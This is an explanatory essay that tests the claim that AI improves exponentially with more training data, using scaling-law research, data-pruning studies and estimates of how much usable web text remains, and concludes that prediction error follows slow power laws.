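# Does AI Improve Exponentially with More Data, and Could It Reach the Top 1% of Human Performance within Two Years?

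## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading models now pass licensing exams in law and medicine, which they could not reliably do when ChatGPT launched in late 2022. People often explain this improvement by saying that AI gets exponentially better as developers train it on more data. This leads to a common forecast that a system that already does well on professional exams should be among the top 1% of people within a couple of years.

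The question combines two claims. The first is that each equal addition of training text multiplies a model's ability by the same factor. The second is that some system will outperform 99 people in 100 by about the end of 2028, counting two years from the end of 2026. Either could be true without the other. AI could improve slowly with data and still reach the top 1% on time if developers improved it by other means, or it could improve exponentially with data but miss the date because the data ran out.

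The date claim has prominent support. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that if "the exponential" continues, which he said "is not certain", AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. The News International's *AI to overtake human brainpower* reported that he told a summit in India soon afterwards that AI was a small number of years from surpassing most humans at most things. That is a much lower bar, since AI only has to perform just above the median to beat most people. His Anthropic colleague Jack Clark had already described progress since 2021 as "compounding exponential", in remarks that The Independent carried in February 2023. All three statements concern progress over time, not how ability depends on data, for which Amodei describes a quite different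 curve.

### How developers make a language model

"Exponentially" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what is growing (the output) and what it grows with (the input). The candidates for both come from how developers build these models.

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than a word. In pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the model would have given that token a slightly higher probability. The program repeats this across all the training text.

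The loss is the average error of these predictions over many tokens, and lower is better. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, its error on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 5% gives an error of about 3.0, 13.5% gives about 2.0, and 100% gives zero.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) argues that predicting the next token is a very broad skill, because a model can match the text it learns from only by keeping all the information that helps to predict it. On this account, the objective itself cannot be cheated, although a model can still memorise passages or rely on surface patterns. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model has absorbed a great deal from its text, but it does not measure how much of that the model can use in an exam.

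In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted, the AI researcher Sam Bowman listed three inputs that drive pretraining: the amount of data, the size of the model in parameters, and compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Compute depends on the other two, since a larger model does more arithmetic for each token and more data means more tokens to process. Developers have tended to raise all three together, so a chart of models improving "with more data" often also shows the effect of larger models and more compute.

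Pretraining is also no longer the only source of gains. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This works most directly where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Many models then write out their reasoning before they answer, which uses extra compute when the model is run (inference compute). Bengio and colleagues report that gains have come increasingly from these later steps. A new model can therefore beat last year's on an exam without pretraining on more text, in which case its higher score is not evidence about the effect of more data.

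### Four ways a score can follow data

Suppose a model trained on one billion tokens scores 10 on a made-up test, and its developers double the data five times. The table shows how the score would change under four different rules.

| Training data (billions of tokens) | Exponential: each extra billion tokens multiplies the score by 1.1 | Power law: each doubling of data multiplies the score by 1.2 | Logarithmic: each doubling of data adds 3 points | S-shaped: each doubling of data triples the ratio of right to wrong answers (maximum 100) |
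|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| 4 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 50 |
| 8 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 75 |
| 16 | 42 | 21 | 22 | 90 |
| 32 | 192 | 25 | 25 | 96 |

The exponential score is the lowest of the four after two doublings and by far the highest after five. Under the exponential rule, each equal addition of data multiplies the score by the same factor, and each doubling contains more of these additions than the one before, with sixteen billion tokens added in the last row. The power law and the logarithmic rule are hard to tell apart over this range, but after ten doublings the power law gives 62 and the logarithmic rule 40. By then the S-shaped score is almost at its ceiling, and the exponential score has 44 digits.

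Ten doublings, which multiply the data about a thousandfold, are a realistic case. Bengio and colleagues describe training sets that grew from billions to trillions of data points. At a rate below 10% per billion tokens, the exponential column would still reach enormous values, but later. Taken literally, the claim that AI improves exponentially with data means that some measure of ability grows like that column.

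Test scores with a fixed maximum cannot grow exponentially for long. A 2026 forum post, *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, argues that scores on any one AI test follow an S-curve, both over time and against the logarithm of compute, and typically rise from below 10% to above 90% in six to 24 months. A commenter objected that the shape is partly an artefact, because people design tests to be neither impossible nor trivial and stop reporting them once models score near the maximum. Both points can be right, and either way the early part of an S-curve can look exponential. In the table, the S-shaped score goes from 10 to 25 to 50, and someone who saw only those three rows could easily mistake it for the exponential one.

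Much of the confusion about "exponential" AI comes from charts with logarithmic axes, on which each equal step multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, as in 1, 10, 100. Write *S* for the score and *D* for the data. A power law has the form *S* = *kDᵃ*, with *k* and *a* fixed. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log *S* = log *k* + *a* log *D*,

which is the equation of a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with slope *a*. Exponential growth has the form *S* = *kbᴰ*, and there the logarithm gives

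log *S* = log *k* + *D* log *b*.

If *S* grows exponentially with *D*, log *S* is a linear function of *D*. The graph is a straight line only when the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis is ordinary. With two logarithmic axes, it curves upwards more and more steeply. A logarithmic rule, *S* = *k* + *c* log *D*, gives a straight line when the vertical axis is ordinary and the horizontal axis is logarithmic.

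The best-known charts in the field show power laws. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, defines scaling laws, the formulas that researchers fit to such charts, as power laws in model size, data and compute. In OpenAI's 2020 charts, the loss falls along a steep-looking straight line on two logarithmic axes. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that automatic scaling had stretched each chart so that the line ran from corner to corner. The horizontal axes covered many powers of ten and the vertical ones about half of one, so the steepness on the page carried no information. The essay also discusses a later OpenAI chart, which plotted the accuracy of o1, a model that writes out its reasoning, on competition mathematics against compute. Only the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so the straight line meant a fixed gain in accuracy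 each time compute was multiplied by the same factor, as in the logarithmic column of the table.

### Growth over time

AI could still improve exponentially over time, which is different from improving exponentially with more data, because the amount of data has also been growing. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training sets grow about 2.5-fold a year and that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year.

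At the first of those rates, data grows 2.5 times a year, which is about 1.3 doublings. On the invented test, the score then rises by about 4 points every year under the logarithmic rule, which is linear growth. Under the power law it rises by about 27% every year, which is exponential growth in the full sense. If data grows as *D* = *D₀gᵗ*, where *t* counts years, then *kDᵃ* becomes *kD₀ᵃ*(*gᵃ*)*ᵗ*, which multiplies by *gᵃ* each year. A weak relation between data and ability can therefore produce exponential growth over time for as long as developers keep multiplying the data. If they stop, ability stops improving, even though its relation to data has not changed.

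The heads of the two leading laboratories describe something close to this. In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025), chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", and named training compute, data and inference compute as the chief resources. If that is right, multiplying the resources by the same factor every year produces a linear rise in intelligence. He called the economic value of that rise "super-exponential", and gave this as the reason exponentially growing investment need not stop soon. His rule is a rough observation about a quantity with no agreed unit, so it cannot settle whether AI improves exponentially with more data. But it contradicts that claim, even though Altman has every reason to present scaling favourably.

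Amodei uses both kinds of language in his early 2026 conversation with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that "the exponential of the underlying technology" had gone about as he expected. He also said that reinforcement learning results improve in a "log-linear" way with the length of training, and that Anthropic sees the same scaling there as in pretraining. The two remarks are consistent because the first is about progress over years and the second is about progress with more training. But his exponential is hard to check. He described it as progress from a smart high school student to a smart college student to the beginnings of professional work, and we have no unit for measuring whether each step multiplied anything. The figure he gave that certainly multiplied was Anthropic's revenue, which grew about tenfold a year.

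Forethought says that AI progress is impressive relative to the time it takes, even if it is not impressive relative to the resources it uses. GPT-3 was visibly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but each new model used about 70 times the compute of the one before.

One measure of ability, the time horizon, does have a natural unit. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes the time-horizon chart as long one of the clearest ways to convey that AI was growing exponentially, but doubts that the measure carries over to real work.

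### What "the top 1%" refers to

The date claim uses another kind of output, a rank. A percentile gives the share of a named reference group that scores below a given result. Someone who beats 90 of 100 candidates is at the 90th percentile, and the top 1% begins at the 99th. When the newsletter One Useful Thing reproduced a chart of AI exam results, it warned readers that the vertical axis showed the percentage of human test takers beaten, not the score.

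A percentile rank has a ceiling, so it cannot grow exponentially for long, however the underlying ability changes. Percentile points are also unequal in size. If scores follow a bell curve, climbing from the 10th percentile to the 90th takes about 2.6 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), while climbing from the 90th to the 99th takes only about one more. This favours the claim, because a model that has already made the first climb seems close to the 99th percentile. OpenAI reported roughly the 90th percentile for GPT-4 on the US bar exam, and the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* describes the result as a jump from the 10th, though Martinez (2024) disputes the 90th-percentile figure.

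Whether a model reaches the top 1% of human performance depends on which people it is compared with. Most adults have never studied law, so a model that answers bar questions as well as an average law graduate very probably already outperforms 99% of adults. If all adults are the comparison group, the forecast came true some time ago. The test is harder if the model is compared with people who sit the bar exam, and harder still if it is compared with experienced lawyers, on legal work rather than exam questions. The phrase "top 1%" also assumes a single scale of ability, whereas Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of current systems "jagged" because a system may excel at difficult problems and fail at some that look simpler.

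The claim that more training data will bring AI to the top 1% of human performance by the end of 2028 depends on five questions. How far does prediction error fall as training data grows? How much does a given fall in error raise test scores? What rank does a given score correspond to, and among which people? Does a high rank on an exam carry over to skilled work? Is the current rate of progress, whatever its cause, fast enough to reach the top 1% within two years? An unfavorable answer to one of the early questions would rule out more data as the explanation, but AI might still reach the top 1% by another route.

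## How prediction error falls as training data grows

Prediction error falls as a model trains on more text, but each further billion tokens lowers it by less than the billion before. The first broad measurements, from 2017, show something close to a power law with a small exponent. A power law here has the form *L* = *kD*⁻ᵃ, where *L* is the prediction error (or loss), *D* is the amount of data, and *k* and *a* are positive constants. A larger *a* makes the loss fall faster.

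### The first measurements

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured the curve for several tasks in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They cut the training set for each task into random subsets, each about twice as large as the one before. For each subset, they searched for the model size that gave the best predictions, which kept models too small for their data from flattening the curve. They scored every model on the same held-out examples.

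Error followed a power law in every field tested. The last column of the table uses the measured exponents to calculate how much more data would halve the error, if the power law continued that far.

| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | about 39,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | about 225 times |
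| Recognising speech | 0.30 | about 10 times |
| Classifying images | 0.35 | about 7 times |

Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would mean that halving the error takes four times or twice the data, respectively. The measured exponents for language were the furthest from these predictions. Two quite different kinds of network had almost the same exponent for next-word prediction, and an improved design lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper.

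Hestness and colleagues also described a region on either side of the power law. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing, and their image classifiers stayed at that level until they were trained on about 25 examples of each kind of object. Progress speeds up as a model leaves this first region, but that happens only once. With enough data, they expected error to stop falling, because some outcomes are random and some examples are mislabeled. They found this limit in toy problems but had not yet reached it in any real application.

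Three years later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the curve for the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For large models with a limited dataset, they found

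*L* = (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095.

Doubling *D* multiplies the loss by 2^−0.095, or 0.936, a fall of about 6%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.095), or about 1,500, times as much data. The constant 5.4 × 10¹³ has no fundamental meaning because it depends on how the software splits text into tokens.

Under an exponential law, every extra billion tokens would cut the loss by the same percentage. With this formula, the second billion tokens cuts it by 6.4%, but going from 1,000 billion to 1,001 billion would cut it by only about 0.01%, if the formula held that far beyond the tested range. The claim that AI improves exponentially with data is therefore far from true of prediction error.

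The 6% figure also depends on the model being large enough to use the extra text. Kaplan and colleagues found that progress slows further if developers increase only the data or only the model's size. A model eight times larger needed roughly five times the data to avoid a penalty in prediction error.

### The Chinchilla formula

A pure power law falls towards zero, and no predictor of text could get there, because people can continue most sentences in several reasonable ways. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore fitted a formula with a floor. They worked at the laboratory DeepMind and trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Writing *N* for the number of parameters, they modelled the loss as

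*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ.

*E* is the irreducible loss, the error a perfect predictor would still make because text is partly unpredictable. *A*/*N*ᵅ is the added loss from using a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. *B*/*D*ᵝ is the added loss from training on a limited amount of text. Their fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, α = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

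They also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the second term is 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.08. The data term is 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.16, and the three terms add up to 1.94. With ten times as much text, or 14 trillion tokens, the data term falls to 0.09 and the loss falls by 4%, to 1.86. Even unlimited text would not bring the loss below 1.77 at this model size. Using ten times as much text and a model ten times larger would bring the loss to about 1.81, with roughly a hundred times the compute.

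The exponent of 0.28 applies only to the part of the loss that more data can remove, while the 0.095 from 2020 applies to the whole loss, so the larger exponent does not by itself mean that the total falls faster. Doubling the data cuts the removable part by about 18%, but that part is a small share of the total loss for a model like Chinchilla. The older formula also overestimates the gains from more data at this scale because it has no floor. Under that formula, 1,500 times the data would halve the loss, but no amount of data can halve a loss of 1.94, because half of that is below the floor.

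Some of these numbers have changed since. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, working for the research institute Epoch AI, checked the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these points badly. One reason was that the original team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other was that the original team's fitting software had stopped too early, as one of that team's lead authors later confirmed.

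The corrected formula has a higher floor and a data penalty that shrinks faster. The table applies both versions to a model with 70 billion parameters.

| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Penalty for limited model size | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited data, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited data, 14 trillion tokens | 0.09 | 0.03 |
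| Total loss, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Total loss, 14 trillion tokens | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| Total loss, unlimited text | 1.77 | 1.90 |

With the corrected constants, training on ten times as much text reduces prediction error by only 0.04, or about 2%. The two estimates of the floor differ by 0.12, more than the gain from ten times the data under either set of constants. So the shape of the curve is much better established than its floor. Fourteen trillion tokens is 28 times the largest amount in the original experiments, so the numbers in that row are extrapolations.

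### What more data did for Chinchilla

The same work contains the best evidence that more data makes models better, which is a weaker and more sensible version of the popular claim. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of text changes the model. The learning rate should fall during training on a schedule that matches the amount of text, but Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all its runs, which made training on less data look less effective than it was.

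Their test model, Chinchilla, used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. The original formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla did clearly better on a large range of tests, including a gain of more than seven points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. A small fall in loss can evidently matter a good deal, although how loss translates into test scores is a separate question. Part of the gain came from correcting an imbalance between parameters and training text, which a developer can do only once.

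The Chinchilla team's rule of thumb was about 20 training tokens per parameter. Their original formula implied about 70, which contradicted their other two methods, but the corrected formula gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the guidance holds. The textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still includes the rule, with the caveat that it minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. Many developers train small models on far more text than the rule recommends because small models cost less to run. A rise in training tokens is therefore weak evidence that developers expect the extra data to reduce loss by much.

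*Skaling* (2026) revises the Chinchilla formula. It keeps the same kind of exponents but lets the penalties for model size and data interact, as they did in the 2020 formula. On one large collection of training runs, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss and the revised formula explained 99.8%. The revision more than halved the error in predictions for larger datasets, but it hardly improved the most distant extrapolations. Refinements of this size are useful to a company planning an expensive training run, but the revised formula is still a power law rather than an exponential.

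Beren points out that clear scaling laws exist only for how the loss on a given body of text changes as a model grows and as it trains on more text of the same kind. Developers have also used "scaling" to mean better data, reinforcement learning and longer written-out reasoning. Those may well improve models, but we cannot use the loss formulas to predict how fast.

### Why the curve is a power law

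Researchers have several explanations for these curves but don't agree on which is right. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways data can limit a model.

If a developer keeps a model's size fixed and trains it on more and more data, the trained model approaches the one that unlimited data would produce. The remaining gap in loss comes from sampling noise, the accidents of which examples were in the training set. The variance of an average over *D* examples shrinks in proportion to 1/*D*, and so does the gap. Bahri and colleagues call this variance-limited scaling. Its exponent is 1, so doubling the data halves the gap. At that rate, the loss soon gets close to the limit set by the model's size, and more data then improves it very little.

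They call the slower case resolution-limited. The model is very large compared with its data, and the difficulty is handling new cases that fall between the examples it has seen. A photograph may consist of a million numbers, but photographs of a face differ mainly in a smaller number of ways, such as the angle, the lighting and the expression. Such data lie on a surface that mathematicians call a manifold, and its dimension, *d*, is the number of independent directions along it. The model has to fill in the gaps between known points on this surface.

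How fast the gaps shrink depends on *d*. Halving the typical gap takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many in a square, eight times as many in a cube, and 2ᵈ times as many in *d* dimensions. The typical distance to the nearest known example therefore shrinks as *D*^(−1/*d*). If the model's error grows as some power *n* of that distance, the loss falls as *D*^(−*n*/*d*), a power law with exponent *n*/*d*. Bahri and colleagues argue that *n* is generally at least 4 when the model fills the gaps with accurate straight-line approximations.

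If *n* = 4, an exponent of 0.095 would correspond to a surface with about 42 dimensions, and Chinchilla's 0.28 to one with about 14. This gap is a reason for caution, because the estimated dimension depends heavily on whether the fit subtracts a floor first. The experimental support is also uneven. The exponents matched the prediction in artificial tasks, where the researchers set the dimension themselves, but on standard image datasets the researchers found the relation "less clear". Sharma and Kaplan, who proposed the manifold explanation, also tested it, but *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that they estimated the dimension only for some small datasets.

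*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) shows, for simpler models that can be solved exactly, that both kinds of scaling are present at once, rather than one replacing the other as a model grows. Whichever resource is the bottleneck has the slow exponent, which depends on the data, and the resource in ample supply has an exponent of 1. If a developer has plenty of compute but too little text, the model most needs more text, which is the resource with the slow exponent.

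Another explanation is that some words and facts appear constantly in text, while a great many others rarely appear. Suppose the *k*-th most common fact appears with a probability proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*s*), and a model learns a fact once it has seen it. After *D* examples, it will have seen most facts up to a rank of about *D*^(1/(1+*s*)). The chance that the next example involves an unknown fact then falls as *D*^(−*s*/(1+*s*)), which is again a power law. With *s* = 0.1, the exponent is 0.09, close to the measured values for language. The calculation is simplified, but it suggests that error falls slowly because most new text repeats what the model has already learned, and the facts it still lacks rarely appear.

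*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* identifies at least three explanations of the slow regime. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) adds that it is unclear how any of these theoretical models apply to large language models. So the power law for language rests mainly on measurement, and theory does not guarantee that it will continue. Theory does suggest where to look for a steeper curve. Bahri and colleagues found that switching to different input data, or adding noise to it, strongly changed the exponent, while merging the categories that an image classifier had to tell apart did not.

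### Selecting the most informative data

If most new examples are redundant, a developer could try to keep only the useful ones. This is the strongest argument for exponential improvement with data, and *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) develops it through theory and experiment.

Selecting the training examples can make error fall faster. Suppose a learner has to find an unknown cut-off between 0 and 100, and each example is a number labelled "above" or "below". After *D* random examples, the interval that could still contain the cut-off has shrunk roughly in proportion to 1/*D*. If each new number instead lies in the middle of the remaining interval, it halves that interval, so the error falls exponentially with the number of examples. Ten examples chosen this way narrow the interval about a thousandfold, and twenty narrow it about a millionfold.

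Sorscher and colleagues worked out the equivalent for a perceptron, a simple neural network that separates two classes with a single flat boundary. One perceptron, the teacher, labels random points, and a second, the student, learns the boundary from them. The researchers briefly train a trial student and use it to measure how far each example lies on the correct side of the boundary. The farther an example lies from the boundary, the easier it is. They then discard the easy examples and train a new student on the rest.

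Without selection, the student's error falls as 1/*D*. If the researchers always keep the same fraction of the examples, say the hardest fifth, the error drops exponentially at first and then returns to the same power law. To sustain the exponential drop, they have to discard a larger share as the original collection grows. The error then falls at least exponentially with the number of examples they keep.

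That last condition matters for the popular claim. In the cut-off example, the learner can pick a number near the middle of a tiny interval only if the pool of random numbers contains one, and each time the interval halves, the pool must be about twice as large. The error therefore falls exponentially with the number of examples the learner trains on, but only as a power law with the number someone has to collect. Such selection can save a lot of computing, but it does not show that a model improves exponentially as developers gather more text, and the supply of text is also limited.

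The result also depends on a reliable way to rank examples, and on having enough of them. With a small collection, keeping the hardest examples did worse than choosing at random, because the student had not yet learned the basics. Sorscher and colleagues confirmed this reversal on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They also report signs of exponential improvement on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers and on ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand kinds of object. But when they compared ten ranking methods on ImageNet, most worked poorly. The best existing methods needed a lot of computing and a human label for every image. Their own method, which needs less computing and no labels, performed about as well.

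*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) disputes how far this can go. It argues that methods which score each example and keep the top scorers generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less. Most then do worse than random selection, because the examples they keep no longer resemble the data the model will face. This is a serious objection, since the exponential fall in error depends on discarding ever larger shares of the data. It does not rule out a better selection method that preserves the variety of the original data.

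Sorscher and colleagues experimented only on images, so their results do not establish an exponential for language models. Selecting useful training data may also be harder for text. In the perceptron theory, every example has a correct label, so hard examples are informative. In text, the tokens that are hardest to predict include phone numbers, typing errors and arbitrary names, which teach a model almost nothing, so a selection method has to distinguish these from hard examples that are informative.

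Choosing good text matters for language models. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and others, which found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on data quality. Better selection could bring large gains even if error does not fall exponentially. If it raised the exponent for language to 0.5, the lower of the two values that older theory predicted, halving the reducible part of the loss would take only four times the data. Hestness and colleagues had already suggested trying data filtering to improve the exponent, after finding that changes to the network did not change it.

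### Whether these are "diminishing returns"

In his essay for Forethought, Ord uses the 2020 power laws to work out how much of each resource a given accuracy requires. He defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. The data required then grows as roughly the 11th power of accuracy (1/0.095 is about 10.5), and the compute as the 20th power. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times the compute. He concludes that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". Each 6% cut in the loss requires another doubling of the data, so steady progress requires exponentially growing resources, which is close to the reverse of the popular claim that AI improves exponentially with more data.

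When loss has a floor, its curve against compute bends on a chart with two logarithmic axes, even if the loss above the floor follows a perfect power law. Ord also says that the Chinchilla results are worse than a power law because their curve bends this way. His point is weaker than it looks, because some of the bend reflects the unpredictability of text, which no training method could remove.

In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, the essayist Gwern proposes that "diminishing returns" should instead mean doing worse than the known power laws predict. He uses the phrase in roughly this sense in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, where he writes that the great increase in size from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did not run into diminishing returns. By this definition, a model that lands exactly on the predicted curve shows no diminishing returns, however many resources its last small improvement took.

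Gwern and Ord disagree little about the facts. They define "diminishing returns" differently, but the choice of definition doesn't change the slope of the curve. Gwern's definition is useful for someone who wants to know whether scaling has stopped working, because a slow and predictable gain is not a sign of failure. Ord uses the ordinary economic definition, in which returns diminish when each additional unit of input adds less than the one before. Ord's definition is the one that matters for the claim that AI improves exponentially with data, because exponential improvement would require each additional billion tokens to add more than the last.

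Gwern's test is also hard to apply to models whose loss is close to the irreducible loss. Checking whether a model has fallen short of the power law requires subtracting the irreducible loss, and estimates of it differ. A model with a loss of 1.93 is 0.24 above the irreducible loss under the original Chinchilla constants and 0.11 above it under the corrected ones, so the same training run could appear to fall short of the power law under one estimate but not the other.

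## How much training text is left, and how far it can be stretched

Each further cut in prediction error takes another doubling of the training text, so progress from data alone can last only while there is enough text left to double again. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much public text people have written and when developers will have used it all. Their 2024 revision gives 2028 as the median year in which a single training run would use the whole usable stock.

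### Counting the text on the web

Villalobos and colleagues started from Google's index, the set of pages its search engine can return, which they put at about 250 billion pages. To find out how much text a page holds, they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that supplies most open training sets. An average page there has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying these gives

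250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Their own median is 510 trillion, because they combined ranges of values rather than single numbers. The 95% interval is wide, from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mostly because the page count could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from other teams' filtering experiments that developers can discard all but 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. But models can train on good text more than once, which the team counts as multiplying the stock by up to five. The two adjustments partly cancel out. For example, keeping 20% of 510 trillion tokens leaves 102 trillion, and counting those three times gives about 306 trillion. In a shorter summary of the work, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024)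 similarly put the "effective" stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, but Meta alone trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion in 2024. The estimate has since risen, mainly because researchers found that carefully filtered web pages train models better than curated collections of books and papers. This made more of the web usable and raised the estimate fivefold. Training on the same text more than once raised it by a further factor of two to five. The projected date could change again if developers find a use for text they now discard.

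### How many doublings remain

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 370 billion tokens in 2020, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in April 2025, which works out at growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Some later models used fewer tokens, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 from July 2025 (16 trillion) and Zhipu AI's GLM 4.5 from August 2025 (23 trillion). Meta's Llama 4 models used 30 trillion, but they learned from images as well as text.

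Qwen3's training set is a reasonable starting point for counting the remaining doublings, although larger training sets may exist. OpenAI and Google did not disclose the sizes of the training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, more than six times its figure for a smaller model OpenAI released the same day, and does not explain the difference. If the 150 trillion figure is right, one more doubling would reach the central estimate of the stock.

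The table starts from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens and uses two growth rates. The first, 2.4-fold a year, comes from Villalobos and colleagues' analysis of about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The second, 3.7-fold a year, is Epoch AI's figure for language models.

| Effective stock (trillion tokens) | Doublings left | Date used up at 2.4-fold growth | Date used up at 3.7-fold growth |
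|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (low end) | 1.5 | mid-2026 | early 2026 |
| 300 (central estimate) | 3.1 | autumn 2027 | end of 2026 |
| 1,000 (high end) | 4.8 | early 2029 | late 2027 |

The slower rate fits the published record better, both from GPT-3 to Qwen3 and from Llama 3 to Qwen3. Villalobos and colleagues give a median date of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Their median is slightly later than the date in the central row because they expect about 400 trillion effective tokens to be available by then. A large error in the estimated stock would move the date only a little, since a stock twice as large would last about nine and a half months longer at 2.4-fold growth a year.

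The date also depends on how much more text developers use than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter would exhaust the stock by 2027, and using 100 times would do so by 2025. Leaving aside the odd figure for gpt-oss-120b, no training set on Epoch AI's list had come near 300 trillion tokens by August 2025, so the 100-times scenario does not seem to have happened.

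Three doublings of training text, from 36 trillion to about 300 trillion tokens, would lower prediction error only slightly. The loss would fall by about 0.03 under the original Chinchilla constants and by about 0.01 under the corrected ones, less than 2% in either case. Some of the added text would also be repeated. If Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens were all different, the 102 trillion distinct tokens in the calculation above would allow only one and a half doublings of new text, and the rest would have to come from repetition.

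### Reading the same text several times

Villalobos and colleagues took their estimate of the value of repetition from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who measured how well models perform after several epochs, or complete passes through the same text. Muennighoff's team fitted a scaling law that converts repeated text into an effective dataset size, meaning the amount of fresh text that would produce an equally good model in one pass. They estimated that repetition can increase this size by a factor of at most 3 to 15, however many passes the model makes. They also found that repetition can make up for losing up to 75% of the text if the model trains on the remaining quarter four times.

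A simplified rule shows why there is a maximum. Suppose each pass is worth a fixed fraction *r* of the pass before it. Then *n* passes are worth

1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − *rⁿ*)/(1 − *r*)

times the original text, and the total can never exceed 1/(1 − *r*). A maximum of 3 corresponds to *r* = 2/3, and a maximum of 15 to *r* = 14/15.

| Passes through the text | Worth in fresh text, if the maximum is 3 | Worth in fresh text, if the maximum is 15 |
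|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| 64 | 3.0 | 14.8 |

In the favourable case, the first four passes are nearly as good as fresh text. Going from 16 passes to 64 takes four times the compute but increases the gain from repetition by less than half. Villalobos and colleagues capped the gain at fivefold because getting close to 15-fold would take far more passes than the one to four that developers typically use. A fivefold gain equals 2.3 doublings, or less than two years of growth at 2.4-fold a year, and a developer can get it only once.

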